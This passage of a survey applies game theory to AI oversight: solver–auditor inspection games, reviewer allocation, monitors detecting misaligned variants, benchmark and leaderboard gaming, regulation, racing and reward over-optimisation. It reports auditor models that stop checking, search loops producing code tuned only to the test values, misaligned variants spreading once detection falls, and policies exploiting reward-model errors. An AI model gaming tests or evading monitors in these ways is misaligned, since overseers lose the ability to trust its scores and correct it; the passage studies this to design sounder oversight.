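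Tsebelis (1990) argued that under a wide range of conditions, harsher punishment has no effect on crime at equilibrium, a result called the paradox of penalties. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) objects that this result is misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. The objection applies when the auditor profits from the penalty. If the auditor in the example keeps a fifth of the penalty, doubling it also doubles the auditor's reward for catching a violation, and the violation rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues review, harsher punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to penalties more than it predicts.

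The paradox does not arise when the auditor commits to audit rates in advance. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that raising penalties never hurts such an auditor. When the penalty doubles, the auditor can halve its audit rate without changing anyone's incentives, and it saves the cost of the extra audits.

Commitment also changes what happens as detection gets harder. Agarwal and colleagues extend their game to checks that miss some violations. Without false alarms, the equilibrium audit rate becomes $\Omega/(dD)$ and the violation rate becomes $c/(dR)$. With the numbers above, that audit rate is exactly the one a committed auditor needs:

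| Detection rate | Audit rate | Violations, committed auditor | Violations, uncommitted auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20% | 0 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 0 | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0 | at least 50% |
| below 0.2 | none is enough | 100% | 100% |

An uncommitted auditor checks only when it expects to find something. As each check becomes less likely to succeed, it takes more violations to make checking worthwhile, so the violation rate rises long before the critical capability. With a committed auditor, the solver never violates until that point and always violates after it, so a clean record is little evidence of how close the limit is. The committed auditor also spends resources on checks that never catch anyone, and on these payoffs it would rather stop. The commitment therefore usually has to come from someone who values good conduct for its own sake, and the developer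 may doubt that it will last.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Two models that learn may not settle at the mixed equilibrium. When the solver improves, training pushes the auditor to check less, and when checks become rare, training pushes the solver back towards improper answers. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training to try to keep the pair near proper answers with few checks. This state is not an equilibrium, but they can maintain it for a while because training changes each model gradually.

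They tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open coding model. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor read the problem and the program, then either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or abstained. Separate, trusted tests established whether the program was correct. Each of the 80 training rounds updated the solver and then the auditor. Before every round, a controller picked one of eight reward tables based on the pair's scores after earlier rounds. The score was 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for a bug that the auditor caught, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a bug that the auditor missed.

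Three baselines had the same number of training steps. One trained only the solver. Another trained both models with simple rewards of 0 or 1, and the third trained both with the default reward table from the controller's set of eight. Agarwal and colleagues count an incorrect program as a hallucination, and measure hallucinations as a share of all samples, including those where the solver abstained:

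| Training method | Hallucinations on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed 0-or-1 rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver only | 62.2% |

The drop from 59.8 to 28.6 per cent is the paper's headline reduction of 52 per cent. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of recent programming-contest problems, the rate fell from 84 per cent with fixed 0-or-1 rewards to 56.75 per cent with changing rewards, a reduction of 32 per cent.

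Much of the gain came from abstaining. A solver can reduce this measure by abstaining more often, and in a side experiment that rewarded abstention, a solver trained alone abstained on 97.5 per cent of tasks and hallucinated on 1 per cent. The main result is better because the solver mostly abstained on tasks it would have failed. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer, it failed on 86 per cent of the held-out tasks it had abstained on, compared with 58 per cent of all held-out tasks. On LiveCodeBench, though, it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems than the model trained on fixed 0-or-1 rewards, and its overall score was below that of the untrained model.

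The run with fixed default rewards illustrates the inspection game. As the solver became more competent, the auditor almost stopped checking. By round 46 it abstained 99.7 per cent of the time, and the remaining bugs went undetected. The default rewards were reasonable in themselves, since the controller's final estimates ranked them third of eight, almost level with the best.

Because of that near-tie, it is unclear why changing the rewards worked. The controller used each table between 8 and 11 times in 80 rounds, which is close to an even rotation, and no baseline rotated the tables at random. So the benefit may come more from varying the rewards than from choosing them well. Each method also had only one training run. In another comparison, 40 long rounds worked better than 160 short ones, which fits the earlier point that the side that adapts more slowly leads. If the controller changes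 the rewards before the models have adapted to them, it learns little about how they respond.

Agarwal and colleagues also proposed, but did not test, a protocol in which a judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of those it passes. The judge would penalise the auditor for any mistake it missed, so the auditor could not do well by flagging nothing. They compared this with a result by the economist David Rahman, who showed that occasional, deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest. In the numerical example, planting flaws in 10 per cent of answers would make checking worthwhile for the auditor even if the solver never misbehaved, so the auditor would keep checking without having to promise to.

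### Dividing reviewers among domains

So far the auditor has had one kind of violation to look for. When there are several domains and too few reviewers to cover them all, the auditor faces the Stackelberg security game that Kim and colleagues propose for AI. The attacker sees how often each domain is covered, then chooses one to attack. Reviewers would be assigned to domains at random and would use ordinary methods there, such as trying to provoke harmful outputs.

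Suppose there is one reviewer and two domains. An attack is worth 5 in the first domain and 2 in the second, or nothing if the reviewer is watching that domain. If the reviewer covers the first domain with probability $c$, the attacker earns $5(1-c)$ there and $2c$ in the second. The attacker picks the larger, so the defender does best by making them equal, at $c = 5/7$. The second domain gets the remaining 2/7, and the attacker earns 10/7, or about 1.43. Splitting the reviewer's time evenly would give the attacker 2.5, and always watching the first domain would give it 2.

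A new capability then opens another domain worth 5. The reviewer's best plan is to cover each of the two domains worth 5 half the time, which holds the attacker to 2.5 on average. The domain worth 2 gets no coverage, because attacking it yields less than 2.5 even when it is unprotected. To hold the attacker to 1.43, the defender would need 12/7 reviewers, or about 1.7. With one reviewer and $k$ domains worth 5 each, the attacker gets $5(1-1/k)$ on average, which approaches 5 as $k$ grows.

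In this example the reviewer limits the attacker's gain but never deters an attack, because a caught attacker loses nothing. If a caught attacker instead loses $L$, the deterrence condition applies to each domain separately. Deterring every attack then requires $\sum_i g_i/(g_i+L)$ reviewers, if each always detects an attack in the domain under review. At $L=5$, the original two domains require about 0.79 reviewers, so one is enough. Adding the second domain worth 5 raises the requirement to 1.29, so one reviewer can no longer deter every attack.

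Kim and colleagues' paper is a proposal with no experiments. They want the game's payoffs to give proper weight to rare, severe failures, since a model may fail less often in medicine than in coding but do more harm when it does. The standard game also does not represent the different kinds of error that human experts, weaker AI models and automated tests make. The attacker in their version can stand for uncertainty about where a model will fail. Planning against that attacker protects against the worst case, but accidental failures are not aimed at the least-watched domain, so an evaluator worried mainly about accidents could do better by putting reviewers where failures are most likely or most harmful.

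### When many followers respond at once

Auditing becomes harder when the number of violators affects each one's chance of exposure. Das and colleagues study people who claim benefits or credit, not AI systems, and assume that when several equilibria exist, the claimants reach the one worst for the auditor. In their example, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An applicant who wrongly claims the higher payment loses 4 if audited, so lying pays $2 - 4p$ at audit rate $p$, compared with 1 for the truth. The two are equal at $p = 1/4$. Just above that rate, everyone tells the truth and the auditor's payoff is close to 1.875 per applicant. At exactly 1/4, applicants who qualify for 1 are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and in the worst equilibrium they all lie, which leaves the auditor 0.25. The auditor therefore has to audit at slightly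 more than 1/4, just as any leader must give up a little when indifferent followers choose the action that is worst for it.

When the audit budget is fixed, whether lying is profitable can also depend on how many others lie. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the auditor can afford 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim the higher payment and the auditor can check 40 per cent of them, which is enough to make lying unprofitable. If everyone lies, all 1,000 claim it and the auditor can check only 20 per cent, which is too few. Both outcomes are equilibria. Das and colleagues prove that with a budget of 250 audits or fewer in this example, everyone lying remains an equilibrium under every audit policy within the budget. An evaluator that looks well staffed while most developers comply may therefore be unable to restore compliance once many of them stop.

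The auditor could also wait to see how many claims of each kind arrive before setting its audit rates. Das and colleagues find that waiting does not improve the auditor's best achievable payoff when each audit has a cost but there is no fixed budget. This result assumes that penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments and that no single applicant is large enough to affect the totals. The second assumption suits benefit claims better than frontier AI, where a few developers make most of the submissions.

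Mohseni considers followers that spread instead of calculating. AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share $x_a$ to humans, while a misaligned one leaves nothing but faces monitors, who detect it with probability $q$ and remove a fraction $\sigma$ of its resources. The aligned variant keeps $1 - x_a$ and the misaligned one keeps $1 - \sigma q$ on average, so misaligned variants spread if and only if

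$$\sigma q < x_a.$$

If aligned variants leave 20 per cent of their resources to humans and a detected variant loses half of its resources, monitors have to detect at least 40 per cent of misaligned variants. The sanction can be anything that reduces a variant's resources, including a developer retiring it or customers leaving it.

Detection gets worse if the monitors come from the same population, because misaligned variants then take the place of honest monitors. Mohseni assumes that the detection rate is $q_0(1-z)$ when a share $z$ of the population is misaligned. If $\sigma q_0 > x_a$, there is a tipping point at

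$$z^{\dagger} = 1 - \frac{x_a}{\sigma q_0}.$$

With $q_0 = 0.8$ and the other numbers as before, misaligned variants die out if they start below half of the population and take over if they start above it. If better concealment lowers $q_0$ to 0.5, the tipping point falls to 20 per cent, and at 0.4 it reaches zero. Misaligned variants that start at 30 per cent of the population would therefore die out when $q_0$ is 0.8 but take over when it is 0.5. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. That removes the feedback between misalignment and detection, but outside monitors still have to detect enough violations to satisfy $\sigma q \ge x_a$. These tipping points assume that variants which keep more resources spread faster, but developers who choose which models to copy could select for something else.

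## How do developers respond to an evaluator's published rule?

A developer can obey a published rule and still defeat its purpose by raising its test score without making its system safer. Much of the theory on this behavior comes from work on ordinary classifiers, such as the rules banks use to score borrowers.

### Faking a passing score

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models classification as a Stackelberg game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each case based on its measured features. The Contestant sees the rule and can change its features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so it changes its features only if doing so costs less than 2. The Jury wants to classify each case correctly according to its original features. In the paper's example, the number of books in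 a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school selected children on this basis, parents would soon fill their attics with unread books.

Suppose a safety test is scored from 0 to 100, and a system is safe if its real score is at least 60. The developer gains 15 from passing and loses 1 for each point it fakes, so it will fake up to 15 points. If the pass mark is 60, systems with real scores as low as 45 can pass. Raising the mark to 75 keeps unsafe systems out, because their developers would have to fake more than 15 points. But developers of safe systems with real scores between 60 and 75 then have to fake points to pass, and a developer whose system has a real score of 70 fails if it refuses.

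If greater capability halves the cost of faking, developers will fake up to 30 points and the pass mark has to rise to 90, which shuts out every honest developer with a real score between 60 and 90. In general, if a faked point costs $1/\kappa$, the pass mark has to be $60 + 15\kappa$. A fixed mark of 75 therefore keeps unsafe systems out only up to $\kappa = 1$, and a rising mark reaches the top of the scale at about $\kappa = 2.7$. Beyond that, any mark on the scale admits some unsafe systems.

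Developers also differ in how easily they can fake points, so no single pass mark treats them all correctly. Suppose a real score of 60 should pass, and one group can fake up to 15 points while another can fake up to 30. A mark of 75 lets the second group pass with real scores as low as 45. A mark of 90 prevents this but rejects members of the first group with real scores between 60 and 75, even if they fake as many points as they can.

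Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when the cost of gaming a rule has a simple form, as when someone with 50 books pays only for another 50 to reach 100. For more general costs, finding even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had misjudged its cost. An evaluator of AI developers would still need a rough estimate of the cost of faking a point, which may change with every generation of models. Keeping the rule secret is unreliable, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

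### Making real improvement pay better

In the models discussed so far, developers could only fake improvement. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2020), model people who choose between effort that improves what the evaluator cares about and effort that only improves the measurement. They worked out when an evaluator can make real improvement the better choice, and proved that if any reasonable scoring rule can do this, a weighted sum of the measurements can too.

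In a simple example, an evaluator combines the scores from a public test and an unannounced trial. A unit of real safety work raises both scores by 1, while a unit of tuning for the public test raises that score by 2 and leaves the trial score unchanged. If the public test has weight $w$ and the trial $1-w$, a unit of real work adds 1 to the combined score and a unit of tuning adds $2w$. Real work therefore adds more as long as $w$ is below one half. If a more capable developer gets $k$ points from each unit of tuning, $w$ has to be below $1/k$, so at $k = 10$ the public test must count for less than a tenth of the total. The evaluator can keep favoring real work by lowering $w$ as long as tuning doesn't affect the trial score. If tuning raised both scores by more than real work did, no choice of weights would favor real work.

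Rising capability can therefore make a published rule more effective. If real improvement already takes fewer resources than faking it, and the resources needed for each fall by half, developers can start twice as far below the pass mark and still find it worthwhile to become safe.

Developers may also try to influence the weights. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) distinguishes spending on genuine quality, on benchmark-specific optimisation, and on influencing the benchmark's design. Firms push for more weight on whatever they are already good at, and they gain more from this when more depends on the score or when the design process is easier to influence. In the example above, a developer that is good at tuning would lobby for a larger $w$, and an evaluator that gave in would be letting the developer, the follower in this game, move first.

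A developer acting in good faith can still end up with a gamed score. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), a language model proposed programs for graphics chips, and a search loop kept a new program only if it beat the current one on a known set of test configurations. The search produced programs that checked for the tested values and ran highly tuned code for them, while the code for other values was slow, neglected or wrong. Selection for a higher score was enough to cause this, so penalties for dishonesty will not solve the whole problem. The paper's bound on score inflation grows with the square root of the ratio of test reuse to test pool size, so a pool four times as large would only halve the bound.

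### Developers competing on one leaderboard

A leaderboard has no pass mark, so what a developer gains from a higher score depends on its rivals' scores. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models the benchmark designer as the leader, who chooses an evaluation protocol under which the developers then compete simultaneously. Each model has a hidden quality, and its developer can use resources to inflate the visible score. This inflation matters if it stops the ranking from following quality. Two models with real scores of 70 and 65 stay in the right order if each gains 15 points from tuning, but if the weaker model's developer needs half the resources to tune and adds 30 points while the stronger model still gains 15, the weaker model finishes ahead by 95 to 85.

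Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied how developers divide their investment among categories such as coding and mathematics. A developer's payoff is its average chance of beating each rival, weighted by category, minus what it spends. The evaluator chooses the weights. If two identical developers face logarithmic returns, a standard logistic curve for the chance of winning, and a cost of 0.05 per unit of investment, each invests $5w - 1$ units in a category with weight $w$ in equilibrium, or nothing if that is negative. A category with weight 0.5 gets 1.5 units from each developer, and one with weight 0.1 gets none. An evaluator that adds a safety category with a small weight may therefore get no safety work.

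Developers' investments may also never settle. If the leaderboard separates models so sharply that a tiny lead wins nearly every comparison, tied developers each want to edge ahead, while a developer that has fallen behind does better by either giving up or overtaking the leader. Raman and colleagues give a two-developer example with no equilibrium in which both choose fixed investments. An evaluator would then have no steady response from developers to plan around.

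Raman and colleagues use data from LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers side by side. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53 per cent. Among 12 developers with enough releases to study, those further behind in a category improved more in it. Each additional 10 points behind was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement. Some developers still kept their own strengths and weaknesses throughout. These results are consistent with developers responding to the published categories, though Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused them. Because improvement is measured by ratings on the same site, we also can't tell whether the models got better or just became better suited to its voters.

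Developers can also compete by entering more models. If two developers each enter one equally good model and the ratings are noisy, each has an even chance of coming first. If one of them instead enters three near-identical copies, its chance rises to three in four. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) studies this cloning and proposes a ranking method that uses each developer's own ranking of its models.

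Combining many tests makes manipulation harder to plan in the worst case, but not necessarily for a particular benchmark suite. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats each dataset in a benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate, so training on a dataset amounts to bribing a voter. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm finds the smallest set of datasets that a developer must train on to win. But a developer only needs to solve the suite it is competing on, and for any particular suite the paper computes exactly how many datasets the developer would have to train on to reach first place.

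### Whether the regulator or the firms move first

Governments can choose to lead or to follow, and Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022) model both cases in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*. The firm chooses a business strategy to maximise its return, and the regulator chooses rules to minimise the losses from AI's risks. The leader anticipates the follower's best response when choosing.

They would let firms lead in civil uses such as shopping recommendations, where mistakes are cheap and regulators cannot foresee where the technology is going. The regulator would lead in military and safety-critical uses, and for any system above a set capability threshold. (A threshold also gives developers a reason to hide capability.)

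The paper does not solve either version for a particular industry, but a small invented game shows what is at stake. The firm's payoff comes first:

| | Light rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Release fast** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Release carefully** | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |

If the firm leads, it releases fast. The regulator then prefers light rules, perhaps because strict ones would shut down a service that people already depend on. The firm gets 3 and the regulator gets 1. If the regulator leads, it commits to strict rules and the firm releases carefully. The firm then gets 1 and the regulator gets 2. Strict rules are worse for the regulator than light ones whatever the firm does, like Bottom in the first section's game, so they work only if the firm does not expect the government to relax them after a popular release.

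### How a weak safety standard can lower safety

Even a regulator that moves first and sticks to its rule can make things worse if it regulates the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a generalist, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both of them. The generalist then invests in safety and performance, the specialist builds on the result, and the two share the revenue, though either can choose not to take part.

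Suppose each unit of safety or performance in the finished product earns 1, which the two companies split equally. A company pays $x^2$ to add $x$ units of either. With no regulation, each company adds safety until the next unit would cost as much as its half of the revenue. Each therefore adds 0.25 units, which gives the product a safety level of 0.5.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4. The generalist can stop investing in safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.4 anyway. This earns the generalist 0.2 from safety, up from 0.1875. The specialist does just enough to comply, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety. The payoffs below include both safety and performance.

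| Minimum for generalist | Minimum for specialist | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| none | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| none | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

The last row shows how a stronger rule can help everyone. Without regulation, each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue, so both do too little. Requiring a minimum from both companies commits each to doing its share. Safety doubles, and both companies earn more than without regulation.

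Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring is possible in every game with quadratic costs where, without regulation, the companies would invest in both safety and performance. These games include cases where safety work makes performance more expensive, up to a limit. A weak minimum can also backfire when it covers both companies, but not when it covers only the generalist. If the minimum is too high, the companies abandon the product.

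What counts as a weak minimum depends on the technology, so an unchanged standard that helps when the regulator writes it can later become harmful. Suppose adding safety costs $cx^2$, where $c$ falls as tools improve. Unregulated safety is then $0.5/c$, and a minimum for the specialist backfires if it lies between $0.375/c$ and $0.5/c$. At $c = 1$, a minimum of 0.6 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.6. At $c = 0.75$, the companies would have reached 0.67 without it, and the same minimum lowers safety to 0.6. Once $c$ falls below 0.625, the minimum has no effect.

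The model also assumes that the regulator observes real safety. If the regulator sees only a test score, the specialist could meet the minimum by raising its score without improving safety.

### Developers racing each other

Developers respond to their competitors as well as their regulators. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous.

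They also find a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to whoever builds it first, but has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20. A lone firm would not build it, because its expected payoff would be $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$. If rivals will build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects −8. Joining the race with a one-in-five chance of winning raises that to −6.8, provided the firm's entry barely changes the risk. Dziuda said in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms that will suffer from a catastrophe either way may as well try to win.

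In this model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI's expected arrival. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Above that number, extra resources can make AGI riskier. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry and lower it in a crowded one.

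In the model, a firm that credibly commits to going slower acts as the leader, and its rivals respond by slowing down too. A rule that binds every firm has a similar effect, which may be one reason racing firms also ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider cautious public development as another way to change the firms' incentives.

A voluntary pause that would hold early on may fail if firms wait too long to begin it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to top speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. Firms that are level with each other both pause if they are only slightly past this threshold, but race if they are far past it. A larger gap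 between capability and safety also requires a longer pause. If safety advances by 0.5 a year, closing a gap of 1 takes two years. When the risk grows in proportion to the gap, firms far past the threshold still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can.

Competition can lead firms to deploy too early or too late. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm can also learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk itself, so firms may wait too long. A regulator would want to slow deployment in the first case and encourage careful trials in the second.

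### When the developer leads

In the release game of Landolt and colleagues, the laboratory leads, and its only decision is how many rounds software defenders have the new model before attackers do. Zero rounds means a public release, and the laboratory can also withhold the model from both sides. Each round of delay lowers the laboratory's payoff by a fixed amount.

The game runs for 48 rounds of about a week each. In every round, the defender and the attacker each attempt one step. Five success rates describe a model's capability: finding a flaw, writing an exploit, turning a patch into an exploit, writing a patch and testing a patch. Once the attacker has a working exploit, the attacker can do damage every round. The damage shrinks as users install the patch, which about 11 per cent of all users do each round.

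Nobody can observe these success rates directly, and the panel of language models that estimated them consisted of five expert roles, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer, all played by GPT-5.1. Each "expert" read the same benchmark results and developers' reports and estimated the rates for five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. Adding up the average waits for each step gives the following times for a single flaw, leaving aside exploits made from patches:

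| Model each side has | Rounds until a working exploit | Rounds until a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Attacker has Opus 4.6, defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

With the weakest model, the defender finishes first on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate that the attacker is faster only with the newer models, although they describe it as the faster side in general. As both sides improve, the attacker's shorter list of steps matters more. When only the defender has Mythos Preview, it is about a round and a half ahead instead of three rounds behind.

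In the full game, the capability gap between the two sides also matters much more to the defender than the level they share. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22, while the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Keeping the attacker at Opus 4.6 raises the defender's welfare to −9.47 and lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.26.

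For the release of Mythos Preview, the laboratory's best choice is 24 rounds of early access (about 168 days) with two flaws, or 12 rounds with one. When Landolt and colleagues redrew the success rates at random within the panel's range of disagreement, some period of early access was best in 80 to 95 per cent of draws, depending on the release. That range probably understates the uncertainty, because five roles played by one model are likely to share its mistakes. The researchers also had no public data on the cost of delay, so they assumed a value from the range in which the laboratory faces a real trade-off. A high enough cost would make immediate public release the best choice.

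The game is simplified in three further ways. Both sides see each other's progress, the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, and play stops after a fixed number of rounds. Real attackers have expenses and would attack less, so equating gain with loss gives an upper bound on harm. Landolt and colleagues argue that full visibility does not affect the choice of release, because the protection comes from the capability gap. Full visibility could still exaggerate the benefit, since a defender that can see which flaw the attacker is working on makes better use of a head start. The fixed number of rounds limits the game to one release by one laboratory. If a rival released a comparable model during the 168 days, attackers could catch up while the first laboratory was still keeping its commitment.

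## What happens when a system is trained against a fixed score?

Like the search for graphics-chip programs, ordinary training can inflate a score without anyone intending it. To train a language model on human preferences, a developer usually asks people which of two answers is better and uses their judgements to fit a reward model that can score any answer. The developer then becomes the leader by freezing the reward model, and trains the policy, which is the language model treated as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

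### The policy's best response

Training usually includes a penalty for leaving the starting policy $\pi_0$. If $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$ and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a Stackelberg game and calls $1/\beta$ the reward strength. The solution is the logit model from earlier with precision $1/\beta$, except that each answer is also weighted by its starting probability. Weakening the penalty therefore acts like making the follower more capable, so $1/\beta$ can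 serve as the capability parameter.

Suppose a model starts with a 0.999 probability of giving an honest answer and a 0.001 probability of giving a flawed one. The honest answer has a true value of 1, and the reward model scores it 1. The flawed answer has a true value of −5, but the reward model scores it 3.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | How often the flawed answer appears | Average score | Average true value |
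|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 2.50 | −3.49 |

A developer who watched only the score would think the last policy was the best. The flawed answer becomes the more common one when $1/\beta$ passes $\ln(999)/2$, or about 3.5. If it had started out a thousand times rarer, this threshold would only have doubled, to about 6.9, because the odds of the higher-scoring answer grow exponentially with $1/\beta$.

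The score in this example is useless because it favours only the flawed answer. Real reward models score most answers correctly, so some training against them helps. Suppose the honest answer has two versions, a plain one with probability 0.899 and a score and value of 1, and a better one with probability 0.1 and a score and value of 2. The average true value then rises from 1.09 before training to 1.24 at $\beta = 0.5$, but falls to −0.33 at $\beta = 0.25$.

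### Over-optimisation in experiments

This rise and fall is called reward over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in models of the GPT-3 generation. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgements, which would have cost too much. They treated its "gold" score as the true value and used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score.

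If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

under reinforcement learning. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it followed $d\,(a - b\,d)$. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the decline was gentler. The best-of-$n$ formula, which they chose using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, also predicted the results up to 60,000.

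Two findings from Gao and colleagues complicate the reading of $1/\beta$ as capability. First, the penalty worked like early stopping. It ended training sooner on the same curve but did not lead to a better one, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Second, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the start. In this comparison of only two sizes, the larger policy did not exploit the score more, and how far training moved a policy mattered more than its size.

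Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, often before they have gone through the training data once. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for the tendency to reward long answers did not solve the problem, and Rafailov and colleagues suspect that the correction may have made over-optimisation worse.

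More preference data lets a policy move further before its true value falls, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved in a simplified model that the gain in true value cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the spread of true values. Past the point where the two terms in the minimum are equal, more optimisation cannot raise the bound and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. With $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the useful distance and raises the largest possible gain by about 40 per cent.

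Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, against 99.0 per cent for $\log M$ and 80 per cent for $\sqrt{M}$. The exact curve is therefore uncertain, but returns to data clearly diminish fast. They chose among or reweighted answers from one fixed model, so they did not test a policy changed by training. They also used no human judgements.

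### Choosing a better score to commit to

A leader can sometimes do better by committing to a score that differs from the true value. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that, before training, gives a slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the scores equal those values and $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the neutral answer 23 per cent of the time. Scores of 0 and 3 raise that to 69 per cent, because the wider gap between the scores offsets the model's initial bias.

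Exaggeration also makes errors more dangerous, so they limit scores to a range from 0 to $B$. They prove that the best score then gives $B$ to every answer whose value is above a cut-off and 0 to every answer below it. The right cut-off is the average value of the trained policy's answers. They tested a smoothed version of this rule by steering 8-billion-parameter models without retraining them. About two-thirds of the time, GPT-4 rated the resulting answers at least as good as those from ordinary scoring.

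The cap limits the damage from a bad score because training can multiply the odds of one answer over another by at most $e^{B/\beta}$. In the first example, with $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the flawed answer could appear at most 5.2 per cent of the time instead of 75 per cent. But to keep that limit fixed as $1/\beta$ grows, the cap has to shrink in proportion, which also leaves the policy less room to improve.

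The threshold rule assumes that the leader knows the true values. If the leader has only the faulty scores of 1 and 3, the rule gives the flawed answer the full $B$ and the honest answer 0, so the flawed answer reaches the 5.2 per cent limit. Capping every score at 1 would have kept it at 0.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that their method tolerates noise in the reward model, but random noise is easier to tolerate than an error that training pushes the system to exploit.

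### Letting the score respond

The developer could also refit the reward model as the policy changes. In STA-RLHF, a method from 2024, the policy leads and the reward model follows by adapting to the policy's current answers. In the example, once the flawed answer became common, people would compare it with the honest one, and a refitted score of −5 would make the policy stop giving it. This works only if people recognise the flaw; otherwise, the refitted model would still overrate the answer.

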